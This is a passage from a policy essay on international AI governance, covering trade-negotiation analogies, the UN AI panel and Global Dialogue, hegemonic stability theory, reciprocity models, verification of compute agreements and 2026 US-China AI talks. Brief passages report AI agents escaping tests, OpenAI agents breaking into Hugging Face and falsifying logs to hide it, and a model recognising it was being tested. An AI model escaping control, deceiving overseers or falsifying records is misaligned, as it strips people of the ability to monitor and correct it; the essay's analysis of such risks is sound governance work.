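Nondiscrimination carries over less well from trade to AI. In trade, extending a concession to everyone lowers barriers further. If the US and China waived a safety test for each other's models, extending the waiver to European models would be fair to European developers but would make everyone less safe. Harm also spreads differently. One country can hurt another's bicycle makers only through the price of bicycles, whereas an escaped AI agent can harm people in a country that has no dealings with its developer. Equal treatment alone would not protect states that might suffer such harm, so they have a reason to join the negotiation.

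### Why a longer agenda can help

Issue linkage means settling several subjects in one agreement, so that a state that loses on one can gain on another. The table gives invented values for three subjects that AI negotiations might cover.

| Subject | EU | China | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests for frontier models | +5 | −1 | −2 |
| A fund for computing power and skills | −2 | −1 | +5 |
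| Market access for any model that passes | −1 | +4 | 0 |
| All three together | +2 | +2 | +3 |

If every state must consent, the three subjects pass only as a package. Each one alone would make some state worse off, but every state gains from the package.

The Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994, worked partly in this way. Developing countries accepted rules on patents and services that many of them disliked, and rich countries agreed to phase out textile quotas and bring farming under trade rules. Governments treated the result as a single undertaking, so a member had to accept nearly all of it or none.

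A similar bargain on AI seems possible. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and govern AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A government that cares less about frontier risk than about computing power might accept safety rules in exchange for it.

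The table leaves out the United States, though, and it is unclear what a global package would offer the country that already has most of the computing power. It would probably have to address cyberattacks, where American officials see some use in working with others.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as a forum where governments, companies and others discuss cooperation and share what has worked.

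The United States soon objected to both. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that it was the only country to push back at the Dialogue's launch that September. In February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN record, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN member states did not vote. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, the Inquirer reported. Cyprus, speaking for the EU, welcomed the panel and asked its members to protect their independence. China wanted capacity-building to be a core issue for the panel.

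The panel's preliminary report, published in July, found that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China another 15%. According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the report also described methods of evaluating AI as underdeveloped and the institutions for independent assessment as being at an early stage. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. A fuller report is due in 2027.

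In September the panel followed with a brief on the Hugging Face breach, which the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises. The panel found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep more capable agents under control. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since a local failure could spread across borders. Although the panel avoids making recommendations, its reasoning supports the case for global rules.

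The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN officials spoke of all 193 member states at one table, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The three blocs asked for different things:

- The United States sent a working-level official, who stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty, as Tanner and colleagues report.
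- The EU wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Its statement, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), added that recent events had shown the need for timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness.
- China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and to focus on capacity-building. Its ambassador also defended each country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

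The meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging: AI holds promise if countries build capacity; gaps in computing power and skills need investment; AI governance must protect human rights and children; and nobody can govern AI alone. None of these would change how a developer tests a frontier model. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not authorised any session after that.

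China and the United States are closer on cybersecurity than their speeches about global governance suggest, although China wants the UN to host work on it and the United States doesn't. In a July paper for a UN cybersecurity body, China asked for a global standard for testing how much cybersecurity risk large models pose, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said in June that the US administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyber threats, risks to infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that it had not decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

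### Speed

Global trade rounds have taken longer as more countries joined them. The UN panel reported that the size of the software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months. The last column of the table uses the seven-month figure.

| Round | Dates | Participants | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 1964–1967 | 62 | 5 |
| Tokyo | 1973–1979 | 102 | 11 |
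| Uruguay | 1986–1994 | 123 | 13 |
| Doha | 2001, unfinished | More than 160 | Over 40 |

Five doublings would take models from one-hour tasks to tasks that take most of a working week. So even if AI talks went as fast as the Kennedy Round, the rules would apply to models far more capable than those negotiators had in mind when they began. The trend may not continue for three years, let alone seven, but it would have to slow a great deal for a negotiation as long as the Uruguay Round to keep up.

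The UN has moved faster than that on AI, though not fast. Governments committed to the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, and the panel's first report appeared 21 months later. At the panel's rates, agents' tasks would have grown at least eightfold in that time. Two governments can move sooner. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and Britain had similar arrangements with Singapore and Canada by June 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). All three arrangements were in place before the UN set up its panel.

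### Consensus

The Doha Round of trade talks is the main warning about consensus, which is how the WTO normally makes decisions. The round's single undertaking tied most subjects into one package. In July 2008 the talks broke down, largely because India and the United States could not agree on when poorer countries could raise tariffs against a surge of farm imports, and that dispute held up the rest of the package.

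WTO members have since reached agreement on a few subjects by taking them out of the package. They began negotiating on fishing subsidies in 2001, agreed on part of the subject in 2022 and brought that part into force in September 2025. At the start of 2026, the rest of the fishing talks and most of the Doha agenda were still unfinished. More than 120 members had agreed on a text to make foreign investment easier, but India would not let them add it to the WTO's rules. In December 2025, the United States told the other members that it considered the nondiscrimination rule unsuited to the present era. An AI negotiation modelled on the WTO would copy an institution that its members are struggling to use.

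The General Assembly avoids this trap because it can act by majority, which is why it could appoint the panel over American objections. But its resolutions don't bind states, so a majority can't make American developers test their models. This is a serious difficulty for the global approach because the United States, which cast one of the two votes against the panel, has three quarters of the largest clusters' computing power. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion among officials and experts who doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the US and China first cooperated on particular problems. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

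### A short framework first

Supporters of global talks can reply that states could first agree on a short framework and leave the detail to later protocols. The framework would set out a common aim, a duty to share information and a procedure for adding rules.

The ozone treaties worked this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research and exchange information, but it did not limit any gas. Governments added the first limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. To keep up with the science, the protocol lets a two-thirds majority that meets certain conditions tighten the limits on gases it already covers if consensus fails. The new limits bind every member without fresh ratification. A similar clause for AI could let members update a test or a computing threshold within months.

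The climate treaties followed the same design with much less success. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not take effect until 2005. The United States never ratified it, and China had no binding target. The ozone negotiators had an easier problem, since a few companies made most of the gases and the largest expected to sell substitutes. Few companies make frontier AI either, but they have no safer substitute ready to sell in place of their best models.

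A framework can also be too weak to matter. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, called it the first legally binding treaty of its kind, but noted that some see it as minimum standards with few obligations. She also criticised its lack of strong mechanisms for reporting and enforcing compliance.

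The most promising subject for a first AI protocol is probably notification of cyber incidents, because all three blocs have shown some interest in cooperating on them. Such a protocol would require less trust than a limit on training and would not take several years to negotiate. Experts in Geneva have also discussed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. But no UN body currently has a mandate to negotiate either agreement, and governments would have to create that mandate while the United States rejects global governance of AI altogether.

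## The case that one leading state must supply the rules

Somebody has to call global talks, pay for whatever they set up and deal with states that break the rules. According to hegemonic stability theory, the rules fail unless one very powerful state does most of this work. Scholars developed the theory in the 1970s to explain why world trade was open in some periods and closed in others. Cohen (2008) suggests in *International Political Economy* that the theory appealed to Americans partly because their country's dominance seemed to be fading.

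### What a leader does in a crisis

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger started the theory with *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of 1929 was so deep and long because Britain was no longer able to steady the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. In a passage that *IR Folks from Times Past* (2012) reproduces, he named three jobs that neither country did:

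- **Keeping a market open for distress goods**, which producers have to sell at almost any price. The United States instead raised its tariffs in 1930.
- **Lending abroad for the long term, and lending more in bad times.** American lenders had cut back in 1928, when a booming stock market drew their money home.
- **Discounting in a crisis**, which means lending cash against sound assets to those who have run short. When Austria's largest bank failed in 1931, foreign central banks lent too little to stop the panic from reaching Germany.

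Kindleberger considered economic stability a public good. A small country leaves others to maintain it because its own effort would hardly change the outcome. He concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer" (quoted in Webb and Krasner, *Hegemonic stability theory*, 1989). He was less categorical later, writing in *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988) that the better aftermath of the Second World War might be due to American leadership, to advances in economics, or to both.

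### Why a dominant state might want the job

Kindleberger's leader carries a burden that benefits everyone. In 1976 the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that the leader also benefits, because open trade makes a dominant state richer and more powerful without much disruption at home. Such a state can also threaten to close its market to a smaller partner, because the partner would lose more from the closure than the dominant state would.

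Krasner's version allows for states wanting different things. Webb and Krasner explain that open trade may enrich every country but some faster than others, so a state that fears a fast-growing rival may prefer to restrict trade and stay poorer. A dominant state can promote openness because its lead is large enough that it doesn't have to worry about rivals growing faster.

The same reasoning applies to testing AI models. Suppose a testing rule delays one country's developers by three months and foreign developers ignore it. A country that was two years ahead would still lead by 21 months, but one that was four months ahead would lead by only one. A hegemon in AI could therefore go first and keep most of its lead, while a merely dominant state might feel that going first was too risky.

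### Paying for the rules or making others pay

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) pointed out that the theory mixes two kinds of leadership, which he called benevolent and coercive.

Suppose five states can each contribute to common rules, for example by running a testing programme and publishing the results. Each contribution takes 10 points from the state that makes it and gives all five states 3 points each. A state that contributes alone loses 7 points overall, so none does. Now suppose one state gains 12 points from its own contribution instead of 3, like the large state that paid for the shared laboratory. It comes out 2 points ahead by acting alone, and the other four get 3 points each without contributing. Such a state is a benevolent leader, even though it acts in its own interest.

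A coercive leader makes the others pay. If it charges each of them 2, they still come out 1 ahead, and the leader's gain rises from 2 to 10. If it charges each of them 5, they each lose 2 and the leader gains 22. They would accept that only if refusing left them even worse off. The testing programme is the same in every case, so we can infer little from its existence about whether the followers are better off.

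### A small group in place of a leader

Snidal's main objection was that the theory assumes states can't act together. Suppose the large state declines until it gains 3 from each contribution, like every other state.

| States contributing | Each contributor's result | Each non-contributor's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | +2 | 12 |
| 5 | +5 | none left |

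Four states acting together gain even without a leader, and each has a reason to stay in the group. If one quit, the other three would each lose a point by continuing, so they would probably stop too, and the quitter would get nothing instead of 2 points.

Snidal went further and argued that a hegemon's decline may leave the group better off. When the large state contributed alone, the five states gained 14 points in total. If all five contribute after the decline, they gain 25, and each gets more than any state did before. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, supported his conclusion but thought his argument unsound and replaced it with a different model.

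The difficulty is deciding which four states will contribute. Any four are enough, but each state would rather be the fifth, which gets 12 while each of the other four gets 2. Hausken and Plümper (1996) agree in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* that several leaders can replace one, but they found that more than one combination of leaders can be stable and that states disagree about which to have.

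Snidal's argument partly fits frontier AI. Much of the computing power is in the United States and China, so a group that included both would not need many other members. But the two are also the states most worried about each other's gains, which is the problem Krasner identified.

### What a leader would supply for frontier AI

A leader in AI could supply the capacity to test models, information about incidents, and access to chips and models. It could also close its market to developers who break the rules.

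The first two are close to public goods. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest that great powers may be a "privileged group", meaning states that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. A leader could publish a test for cyberattack skills, and any number of countries could use it. If most frontier developers were in its territory, the leader would also hear of most incidents first and could warn everyone else. However, few specialists can run such tests. Some safety research also helps developers build more capable models, so a leader might not want to share it with rivals.

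A leader can reward or punish other states by granting or withholding chips, models and market access, but this takes effort. Hausken and Plümper observe that even in trade, shutting out a particular country requires a political decision, monitoring and enforcement. The loophole for chips rented abroad shows that the same is true of AI.

Money also achieves more on some problems than on others. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that need a single breakthrough from goods that depend on the weakest participant. If American researchers found a reliable way to prove that a model is safe, every country could use it, and one rich state could pay for the work. But if five countries hold copies of a model's weights and one guards them badly, thieves will target that country, and the leader gains nothing by doubling its own security. The leader would have to pay for the careless country's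 security or threaten to cut that country off.

### The United States, with its allies

The United States is the obvious candidate. It has the computing power, the developers and the companies that design the most advanced chips, so it could supply all four things on the list.

Belfield (2024) describes how it might do so in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Much as in the proposal by Trager and his co-authors, an international agency would certify countries' regulation, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The United States and allied democracies would also train frontier models together, in partnership with the leading companies. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States has first access to the results.

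The project would grow in stages:

1. The partners agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. They build a cluster, probably in the United States, and train a frontier model under strict testing and security.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they buy newer chips and build larger clusters.
4. They absorb the remaining private and national projects, partly by giving the joint project priority for chips.
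5. They negotiate with adversaries, using evidence from the project to show what it is and isn't doing.

Belfield expects the infrastructure to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is one reason for allies to share the cost. Another is that a project well ahead of its rivals could spend more time on safety. China might also feel less threatened, because allies would be harder to persuade to launch a surprise attack than a single government.

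Washington would make the decisions and consult its allies, whose leverage would come from being able to leave. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines the most advanced chip factories depend on, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of the chips. Belfield thinks the allies could threaten to build their own project, perhaps around European funding, but admits that the threat is weak because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence.

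Belfield also ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely American one. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, but the feasibility ranking looks right, because the current administration would find it awkward to demand that other countries impose duties on developers that Congress has not imposed on American ones.

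### China

China appeals mainly to countries that Belfield's plan would leave out. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. Chinese developers offer their open-weight models for free, and Chinese diplomats put capacity-building first. A government with no frontier developers of its own may care more about this kind of help than about testing models for cyberattack skills.

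But free models give China little power to enforce rules, because a country that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever China later decides. The export controls that China drafted in October would let it withhold more, but would somewhat damage its reputation for openness. China also has much less computing power than the United States, whose export controls limit the chips China can buy. China could plausibly lead many countries on how to use AI, but it is in a weaker position to lead on how companies train the most capable models.

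### The EU

The EU's case for leading rests on its market and its laws. Developers that must follow the AI Act in Europe may follow it everywhere if one set of procedures is cheaper than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, and it allows the EU to lead without other governments' consent. Because the EU has few frontier developers, it is also less tempted to be lenient with its own companies, though American and Chinese developers may suspect it of being too strict with them.

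The EU can close its market to a rule-breaker, but it has less of everything else a leader needs. Its AI Office has a small evaluation unit and depends on foreign companies for most information about incidents. Apart from ASML's machines, Europe has little that a frontier developer can't get elsewhere. Closing the market also doesn't help against a model that its developer never offers in the EU.

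In Kindleberger's terms, the EU is willing to lead on binding rules but unable to, like Britain in 1929, while the United States could lead but is again unwilling.

### Rules in the leader's favour

The main objection to relying on a leading state is that it may write the rules to suit itself. For example, a safety rule that only closed models could meet would also rid American companies of competition from free Chinese models. Blomquist and colleagues expect that great powers may set standards that mostly serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead. They also report a criticism from climate politics that talk of global public goods can disguise policies dictated by the strongest states.

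Defenders of leadership reply that other states must gain enough to join. In the example above, a leader can take up to 3 points from each follower before that follower would rather do without. If a rival offered each follower a net gain of 2, the leader could take no more than 1. Competition between the United States and China might improve the terms for everyone else, if neither competes by offering laxer rules. There is some precedent for a generous leader. Webb and Krasner recount that after 1945 the United States let Western Europe and Japan keep trade barriers that hurt American exporters, partly to keep those countries within its sphere of influence.

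This reply assumes that a state which refuses the rules is no worse off than before, but a leader can make it worse off. Suppose a country gains 4 points a year from chips that it buys freely. The leader then reserves chips for countries that accept its rules, which would reduce this country's gain by 3 points. The country accepts because gaining 1 point is better than gaining none, but it is still 3 points worse off than before the leader acted. Belfield's chip agreement could have this effect on a country that gains little from the safeguards, so a long list of members would not prove that the rules were fair.

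### Quah's case for incentives over power

In *The Rest of Us*, Quah (2026), an economist in Singapore, accepts that one large state can supply order more efficiently than many small ones. But he argues that the theory has a deeper flaw, because Kindleberger took the leader's goodwill for granted. Quah thinks that goodwill depends on what the leader gains and gives up by leading.

The American economy was about half of the world's at the end of the Second World War and around 30% in the 1970s, and is 26% today. Meanwhile, keeping order has required more resources as the world economy has grown. If a leader with half the world's output gains 12 points from contributing, and the gain shrinks in proportion to its share, a leader with 26% gains about 6. It must still give up at least 10 points to contribute, so contributing is no longer worthwhile.

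A state that stops bearing the burdens of leadership may still be able to coerce other states. Quah cites the tariffs the United States announced in April 2025 against nearly 200 countries, not only China. He doesn't expect middle powers such as Canada or Japan to do better as leaders, since they face the same burdens with fewer resources.

He would instead build order on rules that each member has its own reasons to keep. Small states depend on rules the most, so he wants them to form coalitions on particular subjects and admit anyone who accepts the terms. Two of his examples come from trade:

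- The Trans-Pacific Partnership survived the American withdrawal in 2017 under a new name. It has twelve members with over 14% of world output, and China is among the applicants.
- When the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, 16 members set up a substitute in 2020. Quah counts more than 53 now.

Both could work without the United States because it accounts for only about 11% of world trade, but its share of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is nearly seven times that. A coalition of small states could pool its testers and share incident reports, but it couldn't inspect an American model before release unless the developer or the US government agreed.

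Quah's argument is more useful to states deciding whether to follow a leader. Under Belfield's plan, the allies would help pay for clusters in the United States, guarded by American agencies. If Washington later decided that sharing access no longer served its interests, the allies would have received little for their money. They would be safer if they kept control of something the United States needs, such as the supply of chipmaking machines, and made that supply conditional on their access.

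## The case that reciprocity can hold rules in place without a leader

An ally that sells chipmaking machines only while Washington shares access to American AI models is relying on reciprocity. Supporters think reciprocity could also sustain rules between rivals of roughly equal strength, without a leader to fund or enforce them. The main arguments come from two American political scientists, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane.

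### Why rivals who meet again may cooperate

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod describes a tournament in which researchers' computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another for 200 rounds. In each round, the two programs scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both refused. If only one cooperated, it got nothing and the other got 5.

Tit for Tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won the first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It also won a second tournament of 62 entries, submitted by people who knew the first one's results.

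Tit for Tat never outscores the player it faces. Over ten rounds against a program that always refuses to cooperate, it scores 9 and the other scores 14. But two Tit for Tat players score 30 each. If three of them and one constant refuser all play one another, each Tit for Tat player scores 69 and the refuser scores 42. No player in this group enforces the rules for the others or gives up more than the rest.

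Axelrod thought reciprocity could sustain cooperation even between enemies. In the First World War, soldiers in some opposing trenches had no treaty and little trust, but they avoided shooting to kill because the same units faced each other for weeks and could retaliate against any attack.

Tit for Tat copes badly with mistakes, though. If one of two Tit for Tat players misreads a cooperative move as a refusal, it refuses in the next round, the other copies it, and they take turns punishing each other. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. This kind of mistake is easy to make with frontier AI, because when an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign network, the break-in can look like a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would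 convince the other that it had not ordered such an attack.

### How late a breach can come to light

Axelrod's programs saw every move at once. A bloc that skips its safety tests may be able to hide this for months, and it gains more the longer it does. The delay that cooperation can survive depends on five quantities:

- *T* is what a bloc gets in each period when it breaks the rule and the other keeps it.
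- *R* is what each gets when both keep the rule.
- *P* is what each gets when both break it.
- *δ* is the value today of a point in the next period, as a fraction of a point now.
- *k* is the number of periods before the other bloc discovers the breach and stops cooperating for good.

A bloc that always keeps the rule gets *R* in every period, which is worth

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

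A bloc that breaks it gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on, which is worth

[*T*(1 − *δ*^*k*) + *δ*^*k* *P*]/(1 − *δ*).

Keeping the rule is at least as good when *R* ≥ *T* − *δ*^*k* (*T* − *P*), which rearranges to

***δ*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).**

The right-hand side is what a bloc gains per period while it cheats in secret, divided by what it loses per period once the other finds out. With Axelrod's scores, *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, it equals one half. The table uses *δ* = 0.9.

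| Periods before discovery (*k*) | *δ*^*k* | Value of breaking the rule | Value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | 30 |

Cooperation survives a delay of six periods but not seven. When *k* = 1, the condition gives the earlier result for two blocs that test their models, which required *δ* to be at least one third.

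Two features of frontier AI shorten the delay that cooperation can survive. A few months of untested work might give a developer a valuable lead, which raises *T*. If *T* were 9 instead of 5, cooperation would survive a delay of two periods but not three. A bloc may also believe that whoever gets ahead now will stay ahead, and so care less about losing the other's cooperation later, which lowers *δ*.

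*δ* also depends on how likely the two sides are to keep dealing with each other. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Trump told Xi in November that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge. Trump has two years left in office, so if a bargain depends on the two men, the two sides can expect to deal with each other under it for only a fairly short time.

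### What institutions add

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) accepted that American dominance had helped to set up the rules of the world economy. But it argued that the rules could survive as that dominance faded, because maintaining an institution is easier than creating one and its members still need what it provides.

Much of what an institution provides is information. It can collect reports on who is complying, define what counts as a breach, and bring the same officials together often enough that a reputation for cheating hurts them. Better information reduces *k* in the condition above. It can also prevent a round of punishment from starting because someone mistook an accident for a breach.

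One of Keohane's cases was the International Energy Agency, an institution without a commanding leader that oil-importing countries set up in 1974. It did little to stop its members from bidding against one another for oil in 1979. When war between Iran and Iraq cut supplies the next year, it urged members to use their stocks instead, and Keohane gave it some credit for the calmer response.

In *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986), Keohane identified two parts of reciprocity, contingency (each side's conduct depends on the other's) and equivalence (they exchange things of roughly equal value). Specific reciprocity requires both strictly, which protects a state against cheats. But it can also lead to feuds, because each side tends to value its own concessions more highly than the other does. Diffuse reciprocity doesn't require states to track every exchange, but a state can exploit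 partners who don't.

Trade rules combined the two. Nondiscrimination extended each specific bargain to the other members, but if a state broke its promise, the injured partner could still withdraw concessions of no more than equal value.

### Why a state can't simply drop its own safety rule

If country B raises its tariff on A's wine, A can raise its tariff on B's bicycles. This restores the balance that Bagwell and Staiger describe. In the earlier example, a tariff also earned A money. A safety rule is different because it protects the state that keeps it. If China stopped testing its models and the United States stopped testing in reply, Americans would face more danger from both countries' models.

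Suppose one bloc is cautious and the other less so. Either bloc loses 4 points by testing and makes the other 3 points safer. Its own testing makes the cautious bloc 5 points safer, but the less cautious bloc only 3.

| Who tests | Cautious bloc | Less cautious bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 2 |
| Only the cautious bloc | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The less cautious bloc would like to skip its tests while the cautious bloc continues. The cautious bloc could threaten to stop testing too, but carrying out the threat would reduce its own result from 1 to 0, so the less cautious bloc has little reason to believe it.

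The cautious bloc therefore needs a different penalty. Suppose it also sells chips to the less cautious bloc, which gains 2 points from them, and that its own profit only just offsets the risk of strengthening a rival. The less cautious bloc now gets 4 points if both test, but 3 if it skips its tests and loses the chips. The cautious bloc can carry out this threat without losing any points or making its own models more dangerous.

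Withholding chips only works as a penalty if the buyer can count on getting them while it follows the rules. The United States already withholds its best chips from China for competitive reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. So threatening to stop those sales would probably put little pressure on Beijing. Offering better chips would be a stronger incentive, but it would also help China catch up.

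China's strongest comparable leverage is its minerals. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November. Chipmakers and other manufacturers use all three. Market access gives each side somewhat less to withdraw. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models. A government that imposed such a limit for its own reasons could not later impose it in retaliation.

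Reciprocity may work best for sharing information. If China failed to warn the United States about an escaped model, Washington could stop sending its own warnings without loosening any rule on American developers. This would still carry some risk, since a government that gets no warning could more easily mistake an accident for an attack. Withholding information also works as a penalty only when governments share it on an ongoing basis, as with incident reports, because a government can't take back a testing method it has already shared.

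### What the blocs could check, and how soon

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, for example to record data traffic or power use. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A bloc that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been rigorously tested, so the blocs could not adopt the whole scheme now.

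Scher and Thiergart (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but they think greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. Verification is therefore partly a political choice. A government could accept inspectors sooner than engineers could finish a tamper-proof chip, but it would risk exposing its companies' secrets to rivals.

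In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking how chips are used in training, and some later work builds on it. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector could rerun parts of it to confirm that it led to the snapshot. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and a secret run uses 10,000 of them. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random each month would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing the run that month. They would probably catch it within a month or two, well within the example's six periods if each period is a month.

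The sampling method fails if the secret run uses unregistered chips. Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction, but they can't show what its chips are doing. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the lowest figure would be enough for the secret run in the example.

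An inspector can narrow down a chip's location by sending it a message from a server and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that relies partly on such delays. The check takes moments, but it requires the owner to run the software and doesn't cover the chips that China increasingly makes for itself.

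An inspector can compare digital fingerprints of the model that passed a test and the model that the company released, which could reveal a swap within days. This check doesn't cover models that the company uses only internally. The test may also mislead, since Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Developers' records can also be unreliable. According to VOA, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

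These delays cover only the time needed to discover a violation. A government would then have to convince itself that the evidence was sound and agree on a response, while the other side continued to gain. Given access, the blocs could probably verify the location of many chips and the largest declared training runs before long, but secret work on unregistered chips might go undetected for longer than cooperation could last.

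### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

The United States and China held official AI talks in May 2024 and then none for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House described the wider relationship as resting on "fairness and reciprocity" (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026).

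The first round took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department had led the earlier talks on the American side. Moving AI into the trade talks assigned it to officials who were also bargaining over tariffs and minerals, which should make it easier to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

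The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry published separate but very similar accounts of the Washington summit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
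| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government made clear what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. Trump also set a limit on what he would share, telling reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

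A Chinese account of the November agenda was more demanding. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the two sides would have to settle for an incident channel: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen to a side that failed to report. These are close to the terms of a reciprocal agreement. The account also included a common scale for grading risks and a larger say for other countries.

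Washington's public aims were more modest. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release and wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

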